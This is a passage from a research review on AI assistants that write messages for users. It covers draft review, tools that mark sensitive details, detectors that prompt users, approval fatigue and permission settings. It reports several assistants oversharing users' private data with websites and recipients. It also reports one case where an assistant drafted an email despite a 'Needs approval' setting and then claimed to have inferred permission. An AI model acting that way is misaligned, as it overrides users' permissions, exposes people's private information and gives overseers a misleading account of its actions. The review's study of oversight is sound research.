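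The timing of the two ratings is a second difficulty. Participants gave the first before they saw anything the assistant wrote, so it measures an expectation. They gave the second after a series of questions about harm, with the draft displayed again and coloured according to their own ratings. The number of people who worried that the assistant might leak information rose from 25 before that part of the survey to 88 after it. The questions may have produced much of that increase, and an ordinary review screen would not include them.

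Among people who accepted the draft, trust fell modestly, from 6 to 5, and whether the remaining trust was justified depends on whether they rated any items as harmful. For those who rated none as harmful, continued trust is consistent with their informed preference, although a strict reading of the norms would call it overtrust. Trust above the neutral point is hard to defend by either standard for those who did find harmful items, because they had just learned that the assistant would disclose things they wanted withheld and that they would have let it.

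People in the same group were also comfortable with reviewing drafts, the safeguard that had failed them. Their median rating was 6 out of 7, both before and after, for an arrangement in which the assistant finds the data and drafts the message and the user sends it. One participant valued review as a "chance to make additional edits", even unnecessary ones. A final check can reassure users who are poorly equipped to do it, and they may then give the assistant more access than they would if it worked alone.

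### Feeling careful and finding the fault

Experiments on other kinds of work can test this reassurance more directly, because a program or a factual answer is right or wrong whatever the reviewer prefers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass those checks and still be wrong.

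Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high for the defects they missed as for those they fixed, and it hardly changed after they saw the results of their first three tasks.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One program that was meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Repeating the example would not necessarily reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it without recognising what it meant.

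Reviewing a message probably fails in a similar way. Checking its tone, spelling and accuracy takes effort and makes the reader feel thorough, but a message can pass all three checks and still disclose something it shouldn't. To catch that, the reader has to ask whether this recipient should have each fact. Few survey participants appear to have asked this before someone prompted them.

The comparison has limits, because finding a bug takes skill, while anyone can understand a sentence about a hotel booking. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of the silent defects, and beginners resolved 16.7%. The coders resolved 39% of their defects, about the same as the share of people who clearly caught a leak they cared about. The two percentages measure different things and their closeness is a coincidence, but the message reviewers evidently got no great advantage from reading plain language, even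 though one would expect leaks to be much easier to catch than bugs.

Dissanayake and colleagues found one useful self-report. People who said they had checked more thoroughly than usual generally had, and they were more likely to have found the defect. Asking "are you sure?" before sending would accomplish little, since most people who are wrong would say yes, but asking what they had checked might reveal more.

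Visible mistakes also made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If something similar holds for messages, a user who catches one bad draft will read the next one closely and then read later ones less carefully. Many leaks give users no such warning, because a recipient who learns too much rarely writes back to say so.

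Better inspection tools can raise users' confidence without improving their judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows users a record of its steps. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the second, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and marked each as met, unknown or contradicted. It also stated the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the evidence.

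Participants in the last study judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 without it. The green ticks may be part of the reason, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, because the interface showed a requirement as met whenever the agent's own record listed it as met, even if that was false. A tool that marks sensitive passages in a draft could mislead users in the same way if they assume unmarked sentences are safe.

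## Marking what a message reveals before it is sent

Many of the 300 people in the review survey objected to a disclosure only after the researchers had listed the sensitive items. A marking tool points out such items in the message before it is sent. Users still decide what to send, but they don't have to find the sensitive items on their own.

### Detect, judge, mark, edit

Suppose Nora runs a small design studio and asks her assistant to move Thursday's meeting with a client. The assistant looks through her calendar and messages and drafts this email:

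> Hi Daniel, I can't make Thursday because I have a follow-up scan at the hospital, and Tom is off this week because of his separation. Could we meet on Friday at 2 instead? My number is 555-0142 if you need me. Nora

A full marking tool would take four steps:

1. **Detect** every personal detail in the text, whoever it concerns.
2. **Judge** whether each detail suits this recipient and this purpose.
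3. **Mark** the ones that don't, and say why.
4. **Offer edits**, so that Nora can keep, generalise or remove each marked detail.

| Passage | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a follow-up scan at the hospital" | Nora's health; Daniel only needs to know she is busy | Marked; could become "another appointment" |
| "because of his separation" | Tom's private life; the request works without it | Marked; could go |
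| "My number is 555-0142" | Normal between a designer and a client | No mark |
| "Friday at 2" | The point of the message | No mark |

The second step is the hardest, and many tools skip it. A detector that searches for typical personal data would mark the phone number and miss the separation. Other designs judge what to share without marking anything for the user. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives a prompt that instructs an assistant to work out who will read a message and which items suit that reader, but to do so silently and without asking the user anything. Nora might get a better email, but she wouldn't learn that it had nearly included her scan.

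### A panel that holds back a chatbot message

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tests marking on messages that users write to a chatbot, so the recipients are the chatbot and the company behind it. The researchers copied ChatGPT's interface and added a panel that opened when a user pressed send, before the message was sent to the chatbot.

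The panel looked for six types of detail: names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Users could replace each detail with a label, swap in a fake value or, for addresses and birth dates, keep only a general part such as the state or the year. They could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged. For Nora's email, such a panel would list three names and a phone number, but not the scan or the separation.

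*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports a study of ten computer science students at a US university, who did not know that it was about privacy. They did two sets of tasks, such as summarising emails and searching a contract, first without the panel and then with it one to four days later. Without the panel, eight of the ten gave no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details in their materials. With it, nine tried to send sensitive details and saw the warning. Three then masked all the listed details, five masked some, and one masked none. The tenth student hardly used the chatbot.

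That is a large change for such a simple tool, but practice or growing suspicion about the study's purpose may explain some of it, because the panel always came second. After seeing the panel, four students also began to delete details by hand before sending.

Students were much less likely to act on details that the panel didn't list. The researchers had deliberately left health and financial information unmarked to see whether anyone would look for it, and the panel included a note that the list might be incomplete. Only one student looked. Four others noticed something, such as a bank account number, or said that there might be more sensitive data, but did nothing about it. Three students also thought at first that the panel had already masked what it listed. Someone who believes that will send the message and disclose everything, so a marking tool has to make clear whether it has changed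 the text or only marked it.

The students learned techniques more than principles. Before the sessions, three of the ten mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect information in ChatGPT. At least a week afterwards, all ten did. Their ideas of what counts as sensitive, and why it matters, barely changed. The panel included answers to common questions about this, but only two students opened them and only one read any. The students may have been recalling the panel's menu when they answered the later survey, and their answers don't show that they would mask anything in the real ChatGPT.

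Seven students found the panel's interruptions helpful, but two of them also found the repeated warnings tedious, especially about details they considered harmless. One complained that the panel "popped up every time" even though he saw little risk in sharing names. Students suggested that the panel remember their choices. For email, the judging step that the panel lacks would probably help more than remembering choices, because nearly every email contains names and a client learns nothing from seeing his own.

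### What people remove when a tool marks it

Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, measured the effect of marks with a comparison group. They had 188 people answer a chatbot's questions about using AI in job interviews. The participants wrote their own answers, and the researchers would read the transcripts. At the end, one group could edit a marked transcript, a second could edit an unmarked one, and a third could not edit. The marks were red wavy underlines, each with a short explanation and two suggested replacements, one a placeholder and the other a vaguer phrase.

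With marks, people removed 41.2% of the identifying details in their transcripts, while people who edited without marks ended up with 2.6% more than they started with, because some added to their answers. The marks were assigned at random, so this is stronger evidence than the panel study. The answers edited with marks remained about as relevant, clear and specific as those in the other groups.

Li and colleagues counted every identifying detail, whether or not the person minded sharing it, so some of the fall in disclosure they measured may have been unnecessary. In the panel study, one student masked names she was happy to share, because masking them took only a click. The quarter of participants who began with the most details, about 13 each, also removed the smallest share of them, 36% on average, compared with 62% for the quarter who began with the fewest.

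People who edited with marks and those who edited without them felt about equally in control, rating their sense of control 4.08 and 3.92 on a five-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their confidence in what they had shared was also almost identical. Editing without marks reassured people without protecting them, much as reviewing a draft did in the survey of 300. Marks brought people's actual protection closer to how protected they felt, but that feeling did not indicate how well they had protected themselves.

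### When writers disagree with the marks

In *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024) had already shown how often people reject such marks. In 2023 they interviewed 21 Reddit users and ran a disclosure detector on the users' own posts. The readers of such posts are mostly strangers, but they may include a former partner or a relative.

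The detector marked 851 passages. Participants agreed that 58% of them were risky disclosures, but changed or said they would change only 15%. Even when they agreed that a passage was risky, they left it unchanged 72% of the time. This was often a considered choice. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the passages they changed at 3.61 for risk and those they kept at 2.22, and they rated the kept passages as more important to the post. A low rate of editing can therefore mean that a tool has informed people well. A company that judged its marks only by how much text users delete would push users towards saying too little.

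Participants most often rejected a mark because they didn't mind sharing the information. The second most common reason was that the mark made no sense, such as one on the word "the". In 28 cases the detector had ignored the setting, for example by marking a city in a forum about that city. In the terms of contextual integrity, it identified the type of information but didn't account for the recipient.

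Labels such as "health" or "location" helped people understand why a detail was marked. They accepted 65% of labelled marks and 46% of unlabelled ones, although they always saw the unlabelled version first. They also wanted to know who could use a detail against them. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) explores this idea with a story about Emma, who wants advice about an ex-partner who is harassing her. One imagined tool highlights risky words in her post, another gives the post an overall privacy score, and a third shows her who could identify her from it. An assistant can easily name the reader of an email because the address is already in the draft.

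### Marking what an assistant reads

*PrivWeb*, an add-on for assistants that use websites, marks personal data at an earlier point, before the assistant reads the web page (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the survey of 300). The recipients are the assistant and the company that runs it. For instance, a user might send an assistant to a university's finance site to download receipts, on pages that also show an ID number and bank details.

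PrivWeb uses a language model on the user's own computer to find personal data, highlights it for about three seconds, and hides it from the assistant unless the user allows access. For financial information, ID numbers, online identities and email addresses, it stops the assistant and asks the user to allow or deny access. It hides less sensitive data, such as names and addresses, without stopping the task and lists it in a side panel. Interrupting only for the more sensitive data reduces the tedium that the students complained about. Data also stays hidden if the user ignores PrivWeb's marks, which makes inattention safer than it was with the students' panel, where users who ignored the panel sent the data.

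In a technical test on 2,189 pieces of personal data, the model identified 75.4% correctly. It identified every postal address, but only 72.5% of ID numbers and 71.1% of online identities, two of the types that are supposed to make the assistant stop.

Fourteen people then tried three versions: the full tool, one that showed marks but gave no choice, and one with neither. They rated the full tool best at protecting personal information, and 13 of the 14 preferred it. The version with marks but no choice frustrated people, and one said it was "almost better not to tell me anything at all". Ratings of perceived control did not differ significantly between the versions.

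These are all opinions. The researchers did not report how much personal data reached the assistant in each version of the user test, so it is unclear whether users were as well protected as they felt. Users could click on anything PrivWeb had missed to hide it, but they seldom did. A tool that misses about a quarter of the data and makes people feel well protected could easily lead them to trust it too much.

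### Moving the marks to an assistant's email

None of these four studies marked a message that an assistant had written to another person. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), the experiment with 450 people described below, came closer. Its detector checked assistants' messages to others and reminded users of possible leaks. The detector missed some leaks but rarely raised a false alarm.

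Marks may well be more useful on an assistant's draft than on a user's own writing. Reddit users knew what they had put in their posts and usually had a reason for it. Nora may not know that her assistant found out about Tom's separation, let alone that it told Daniel. A mark would give her new information, and she has less reason to defend a sentence she didn't write.

But ordinary correspondence needs different details marked than an interview transcript does. Removing names and employers from a transcript protects people because readers then can't easily tell who is speaking. Daniel knows who Nora is, so removing her name from the email wouldn't protect her. The harm lies in what the email says about her health. The 41.2% reduction was in identifying details, so it gives little idea of how many unwanted disclosures marks would prevent in ordinary correspondence.

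Some edits that work in a transcript don't work in a message either. In the interview study, 75% of the edits made with marks replaced a detail with a placeholder, but a client would find it odd to read that Nora has a "health information 1" on Thursday. Fake values would be worse, because she would be lying to him. An assistant has to offer a natural sentence that reveals less, and Nora has to check that it is still true.

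Marks also need to reflect whom a detail concerns. The students could treat each name or address separately, but they always handled all details of one type the same way. One said she was more careful with her own contact details than with other people's, which she called "not good". In Nora's email, the mark "about Tom, who hasn't agreed to this" would probably be more useful than "family".

### Searches and clicks leave no draft to mark

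Even perfect marks on the final email would miss what an assistant reveals on the way there. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, studied this with assistants that shop online. In their running example, a user with diabetes asks for cheap glucose test strips, and the messages she shares with the assistant also mention her divorce. The website needs to know about the test strips but not about the divorce. It can learn of the divorce in four ways:

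| | Stated outright | Open to inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Typed text** | Searching for strips "for recently divorced women" | Searching for strips "for single mom" |
| **Clicks and scrolling** | Choosing a "Recently Divorced" filter | Browsing a section for single mothers |

The recipient is the website or a company that tracks its visitors. Nobody attacks the assistant, and the user never sees a message she could correct.

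Researchers wrote 180 shopping tasks and ran each with two web-assistant programs and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs on the live Amazon and eBay sites. A language model checked each action for information that the task did not require. Every combination of program and model revealed such information. On Amazon, the Browser-Use program with GPT-4o revealed unnecessary information 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typed text.

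Roh and colleagues overgeneralise when they conclude from such figures that behaviour reveals about five times as much as text. On eBay, the same program and model revealed information through typing in 58 cases and through behaviour in 28. The ratio also covers only information stated outright. Adding the cases where a website could infer the information brings the Amazon totals to 950 for behaviour and 507 for text, a ratio of less than two to one.

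Many of the disclosures were also mild. The researchers counted a wish for Bluetooth as an unnecessary disclosure, although the user had said she wanted it and choosing a Bluetooth filter reveals little that is sensitive. The model that checked the actions could see the user's request and the assistant's stated next goal, which a website cannot, so it may have found inferences that no website would draw. The study shows that clicks can disclose information about a user, but its counts are weak evidence of how much harm those disclosures do.

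Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* also reports tests from September 2025 in which the researchers gave ten shopping requests to each of three commercial products. Perplexity's Comet pasted large parts of users' conversations into websites' search boxes. When it looked for a therapist, it entered a forwarded email that described childhood abuse and named the user's medication and employer. ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's own browser assistant revealed nothing unnecessary. Two of the four researchers work for Brave, the test was small, and the products may have changed since.

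Software could mark what a search reveals before the assistant submits it, as the students' panel did with chatbot messages. *ToolMinimize* (2026) intercepts each call an assistant makes to a tool, such as a search, and rewrites it to remove unnecessary personal data without involving the user. Clicks are harder to check, because a web assistant often selects a button by its number on the page. A checker would have to look up the button's label and consider what pressing it implies about the user. Asking the user about each click would also be far more tedious than the warnings about names.

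Telling an assistant to protect privacy is an unreliable substitute for marking what a message reveals. In the *ToolMinimize* tests, 81.5% of GPT-4o's tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data, and 36.0% still did with a privacy instruction. When Roh and colleagues told a GPT-4o shopping assistant to avoid irrelevant information, its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They tested this with only 13 invented users, so the rise may not be typical.

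Removing the unnecessary information before the assistant started worked better. It raised the completion rate for shopping tasks by up to 17.9 percentage points, although the Browser-Use results relied on the assistant's own model to judge success. An assistant cannot reveal a fact through typing or clicking if it never received that fact. Nora's assistant needed her calendar to move the meeting, but a calendar that showed Thursday as "busy" would have been enough.

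## Asking the user only when a message looks sensitive: an experiment with 450 people

Marks on a draft help only if the user reads it, and a user who has to read every draft saves little work. Risk-contingent autonomy is meant to save that work while still letting the user check sensitive messages. The assistant sends messages without asking the user unless a sensitivity detector finds something in the draft that the user may not want to share.

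*Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with an assistant that always asks and one that never asks. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the survey of 300. The team later revised the analysis, added a test of the detector and renamed the paper *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*.

### A chat with real secrets in it

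The 450 participants, all in the United States, each took part in a group chat in which software played the other people. Some had a weekly update meeting with two colleagues, and others planned a family trip with an aunt and a cousin. Beforehand, participants described their tasks and plans, or their travel wishes and budget, and named three things they wouldn't want the others to know. In the work chat, these were a difficulty or habit at work, a plan for a coming weekday, and something from their personal life.

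An assistant then wrote five messages in each participant's name. The script gave it many chances to reveal private information. One colleague asked whether anything fun or stressful was happening outside work, and the other proposed a workshop for the next day. If the calendar showed a medical appointment that day, declining and giving the reason would reveal it.

The researchers varied what the assistant could read:

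- **Full access:** the participant's notes and calendar, including the three secrets.
- **Privacy-aware access:** the participant's data without the secrets.
- **No access:** none of the participant's data.

They also varied when the assistant asked for approval: before every message, only when the detector found a risk, or never. This made nine combinations, with 50 people in each. The detector and its reminders worked the same way in all nine, so people who approved every message also got a warning about the risky ones. Comparing constant with selective approval therefore tests the effect of when the assistant asks, not whether a warning is better than none.

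About half of the messages the assistant wrote with full access (377 of 750) revealed something the participant had asked to keep private.

### Concern, trust and willingness to use

When the assistant asked before every message, what it could read strongly affected people's attitudes toward it. Compared with full access, privacy-aware access lowered people's privacy concern by 1.39 points on a seven-point scale and raised their trust by 0.88 and their willingness to use the assistant by 1.10. With no access, concern fell by 2.07 points, and trust and willingness both rose by 0.97.

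Selective prompts also helped when the assistant had full access. Concern was 0.79 points lower than with constant approval, and trust was 0.49 points higher. Willingness to use the assistant was 0.67 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. People rated an assistant that never asked about the same as one that always asked, so approving every message did not increase their trust.

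Adding up the coefficients from the study's regression gives the trust in each version, relative to an assistant with full access that asks every time:

| When the assistant asks | Full access | Privacy-aware access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every message | 0 | +0.88 | +0.97 |
| When it detects a risk | +0.49 | +0.65 | +0.87 |
| Never | −0.09 | +0.86 | +0.65 |

With constant approval, people trusted the assistant that had access to their secrets 0.88 points less than the one that didn't. With selective prompts, the gap was only 0.16. Zhang and colleagues call this a flattening of the effect of personalization and see it as the design's main promise, because users could let an assistant read more without trusting it less.

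By the published counts, though, the 100 people in the middle row without full access never saw a prompt. Their assistant had no secrets to reveal, and none of the detector's three false alarms in the whole study occurred in their two groups. The paper's statement that everyone in the selective condition received a correct prompt can therefore hold only for the 50 with full access. Unless the instructions told the other 100 otherwise, they were using an assistant that never asks. Their trust differs from the row below by about 0.2 points, in one direction for privacy-aware access and in the other for no access, which gives an idea of how much these figures vary by chance.

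People also trusted an assistant that didn't have their secrets more than one that had them and asked at the right moments, even if the first assistant never asked anything. But the researchers could build the first assistant only because participants had written down which information to leave out.

### Why fewer questions felt like more control

Participants rated their agreement with four statements about control, such as that they controlled what personal information the assistant shared. With full access, selective prompts produced higher ratings than constant approval. Among people for whom the detector made no mistakes, the difference was 0.62 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.08).

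This seems backwards, since someone who approves every message can stop any of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and gives them responsibility without helping them carry it out. Tiredness is a weak explanation when the chat has only five messages. A likelier one is that users interpret the two kinds of pause differently. An assistant that pauses before "Friday works for me" as readily as before a remark about credit card debt gives no sign that it can tell them apart. When it pauses only for the debt, the user can see the safeguard working and is asked to decide about something that clearly matters.

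Evidence from another kind of task also suggests that people care about when an assistant asks them a question, not only how often. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised assistants through long tasks. Confirming at intermediate points cut the time they needed by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it. An earlier study had found that people were dissatisfied with confirming only at the end.

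Selective prompts did not make people feel more in control in every case. The share who felt in control was highest, at 86%, in the two groups that approved every message from an assistant that had no access to their secrets. It was lowest, at 42%, among people whose assistant had full access and never asked for approval. People found approving every message inadequate mainly when the drafts kept revealing private information.

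The researchers' statistical model uses people's feeling of control to help explain why revealing secrets reduced trust less with selective prompts. With constant approval, people felt less in control when the assistant revealed secrets, and those who felt less in control trusted it less. In the sample without detector errors, this loss of control accounted for a drop in trust of about a quarter of a point. With selective prompts, it accounted for almost none. The model fits the data, but people rated their control and trust in the same survey after the chat, so it can't establish that one caused the other.

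Feeling in control can also do harm. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, tested the idea that people who feel more in control of their private information become more willing to disclose it. If they disclose enough, a technology built to protect them leaves them more exposed. For instance, someone reassured by selective prompts might connect the assistant to a second mailbox. The prompts are worth this risk only if they stop enough disclosures to outweigh it.

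### Who noticed the disclosures

After the chat, participants answered a survey question about whether the assistant's messages had contained any sensitive information. Based on their own earlier lists, all 150 people with full access should have said yes, but only 94 did.

| When the assistant asked | Said yes | Said yes and removed something |
|---|---|---|
| When it detected a risk | 34 of 50 (68%) | 28 |
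| Before every message | 31 of 50 (62%) | 30 |
| Never | 29 of 50 (58%) | No chance to |

The data do not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that risk-contingent autonomy helps users identify leaks. The difference between selective and constant approval is three people, and the paper's own model estimates it at 6 percentage points with an interval from −13 to +24, so selective prompts may have made people either more or less likely to notice leaks.

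However, slightly more people removed something under constant approval. Of the 31 who noticed a disclosure, 30 did so, compared with 28 of 34 under selective prompts. Those are 60% and 56% of the full groups of 50. The difference is again too small to mean anything, and it doesn't support the idea that selective prompts made people better at oversight. The counts include anyone who removed at least one item, so some of these people may have missed other disclosures, since the average participant with full access had about two and a half messages that leaked.

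The 16 people in the selective group who said no are the most puzzling, because each had received at least one correct prompt about a secret from their own list. Some may have been thinking of the final version, after their edits. Others may have read the sentence in context and decided it was harmless, in which case their answer would reflect an informed preference, not a failure. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish these people from those who clicked past the warning.

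So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper. When the assistant had full access, selective prompts made people feel more in control and trust it more, but they caught disclosures only about as often as people who checked everything. Selective prompts could still be worthwhile for users because they achieve this with fewer interruptions.

### What the detector missed

The selective design depends on the detector, because nobody checks the messages it doesn't flag. The detector used in the chats was built on GPT-4o and followed two steps taken from PrivacyLens. It first listed facts in the user's data that the user should not share with the message's audience, then judged whether the message revealed any of them.

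Two researchers later read all 2,250 messages and marked those that disclosed something from a participant's list. The detector had correctly flagged 316, missed 61 and raised 3 false alarms. Two standard measures summarise this:

precision = correct warnings ÷ all warnings = 316 ÷ 319 = .991

recall = correct warnings ÷ all disclosures = 316 ÷ 377 = .838

A user could therefore believe nearly every warning. But the detector missed about one disclosure in six, so users also need to know how often a message without a warning leaks a secret. Across the whole study, the detector passed 1,931 messages, of which 61 (3.2%) leaked. That rate makes the detector look better than it is, because two thirds of the messages came from assistants that had no secrets to disclose. When assistants had full access, the detector passed 432 messages, and 61 of them leaked (14%, or about one in seven).

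Such a miss does more harm with selective prompts. With constant approval, the user still has to approve the draft and may catch what the detector missed, but with selective prompts the assistant sends it without asking. This happened to 21 of the 50 people with full access and selective prompts, each within five messages.

The true share of participants with a missed disclosure may be even higher, because the researchers replaced 11 people for whom the detector had missed a disclosure and never given a correct warning. They did this so that everyone in the selective condition would experience the design as intended. If all 11 were in the full-access group, keeping them would have raised that group's share from 42% to 52%.

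In research on older kinds of automation, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) defines reliance as taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well, and compliance as acting on an alarm. People who see frequent misses start to monitor the system more closely, and people who see many false alarms lose time checking each one. But people can correct for misses only if they see them, and the sender of an email often won't.

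Warnings on some items can even make the others look safer than they would with no warnings. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this with false news headlines. When some carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them, people judged the false headlines without a warning to be more accurate. If the effect carries over to messages, a user who has just seen the assistant stop to ask about one secret will be quicker to assume that everything else it sent was fine. Nobody has measured this for assistants, but it would make a detector that catches five in six disclosures riskier than its recall suggests.

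Among participants with full access, the 56 who had at least one disclosure the detector missed rated their trust in the assistant 0.58 points lower than the 92 whose disclosures were all detected. This difference is slightly larger than the gain from selective prompts. The 56 were no more likely than the others to say that the messages contained sensitive information, so their lower trust may not mean that they noticed the misses. The comparison also pools all three approval conditions. The misses were not randomly assigned, so people with subtler or more serious secrets may have had both more misses and less trust.

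### A more watchful detector

GPT-4o is an old model, and Zhang and colleagues ran newer ones on the same 2,250 messages. The newer models missed far fewer disclosures but raised more false alarms. Half the messages in the full-access groups leaked, which is surely far more than in ordinary correspondence, so it helps to recalculate for a calmer mailbox. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 messages, 50 of which reveal something the user would want to stop, and the detectors make errors at the same rates as in the study:

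| Detector | False alarms in the study | Misses in the study | Prompts per 1,000 messages | Needless prompts | Leaks sent without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 61 | 43 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 19 | 61 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42 | 16 | 69 | 21 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 106 | 7 | 103 | 54 | 1 |

Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8 looks worthwhile, because it stops about five more leaks and adds 18 questions. Switching from Claude Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 adds another 42 questions but stops only one or two more leaks, and over half of all the questions are then unnecessary. DeepSeek V4 Flash does nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, and it is small and open enough that users might run it themselves, so the check would not have to send their data to another company.

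All of these rates are probably better than they would be with a real mailbox. Each participant's data was a short set of notes and calendar entries containing the three secrets and a few harmless items, and finding a secret in ten years of email is harder. The worked example in the detector's instructions also had the same format as this data and came from the same family-trip scenario. The detector judged each message separately, whereas the human readers counted secrets that became clear only from several messages together.

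A more basic gap was that the detector's instructions covered only sensitive information about the user. In the email that Nora's assistant drafted to a client, such a detector would look for her hospital scan but could miss her colleague Tom's separation, even though Tom is the only person involved who has no chance to object. It might also miss Matt Robb's address, because it compares facts with audiences and would not check whether Robb had agreed to the visit.

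### When trust should ignore what the assistant knows

The gap in trust between the two assistants shrank from 0.88 to 0.16, which is good news only if the assistant with full access deserved nearly as much trust as the one without the secrets. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, and the smaller gap here looks like a case of that.

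It could still be justified. A draft can harm the user only if it reaches other people, so an assistant that drafts a bad message but reliably stops for approval does no harm. If the detector caught almost everything and users removed what they objected to, the two assistants would be about equally safe and should be trusted about equally. A user who still trusted the assistant less because of its bad drafts would be trusting it too little.

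The assistants were probably not equally safe. The detector caught 84% of the leaking messages, and 56% of the selective group said they had noticed something sensitive and removed at least one item. If those people removed everything the detector flagged and nobody else removed anything, the prompts stopped a little under half of the leaks. This estimate is crude, and the real figure could be higher because people who answered no to the survey question may also have edited messages. The assistant with privacy-aware access leaked none of the listed secrets. A trust gap of 0.16 is small for that difference, although with groups of 50 the true gap could easily be half a point.

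The comparison with constant approval is more informative because the drafts were the same in both groups. The assistants also had the same access, and about the same number of people removed something, but a missed disclosure could go out unseen only in the selective group. That group still trusted its assistant half a point more, which better protection can't explain. Convenience may explain it, but convenience is a poor reason to believe that an assistant protects private information.

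Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which means trusting particular parts of a system to different degrees. A well-informed user of a selective assistant would distrust its drafts, trust its warnings, and have only moderate trust in its decisions to send messages without asking. The experiment measured trust only in the assistant as a whole, so its results don't show whether anyone reached that view. An assistant could encourage it by occasionally showing users a few messages it had sent without asking, so that they could discover sensitive ones it had failed to flag while there was still time to change how they use it.

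### After the fiftieth prompt

No participant saw more than five prompts, and 99% of the warnings were correct. In daily use, the habit of pressing "approve" can make prompts less effective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have described this approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight, and that Microsoft has argued for asking people to review only the actions that are uncertain or could do more harm.

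Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding assistant approve 97% of its requests to run commands. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care.

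The decline supports asking less often. More worrying, five in six testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so asking fewer questions would not have stopped them. The prompts in the chat experiment worked better, perhaps because they came with a warning about the content instead of only asking for approval. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so people do say no when a question gives them something to judge.

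*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and argues that a system that sends more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than one that sends fewer. By that reasoning, a detector should sometimes not ask about a minor disclosure it is unsure of, so that the user stays alert for a serious one. To do this, it would have to estimate how serious each disclosure would be, which the detector in the chat experiment did not do.

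Anthropic has gone further and removed most of these questions. In October 2026 it announced the same automated check as the default for most of its Claude apps. The check lets safe actions go ahead, and when it blocks a risky one, the assistant looks for another way to do the task. This works well for a command that would delete a database, which hardly anyone wants, but less well for a message, because people differ on whether a cousin should hear about their debts.

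People disagree about what is risky even for commands and similar actions. Reviewers who labelled 125 actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People probably disagree more about personal disclosures. The chat experiment covered only two settings, with invented listeners and nothing at stake if a secret got out. It also used one detector with one threshold for all 450 people, so someone who talks freely about money would get the same prompt about the same sentence as someone who never does, and would soon learn to ignore it.

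## Rules set in advance: an experiment with allow, ask and never

Standing rules let users decide in advance what an assistant may do, instead of relying on one threshold for everyone. Muse's "always allow" is one such rule. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial assistants in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot offers three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

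Such settings don't always work as labelled. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking, and when questioned it claimed to have inferred permission from the request. A draft reveals nothing until someone sends it, but only blocking the tool would have prevented this.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether standing rules protect people who don't work in software. The rules protected them less well than asking them about every action.

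### From tools to four kinds of consequence

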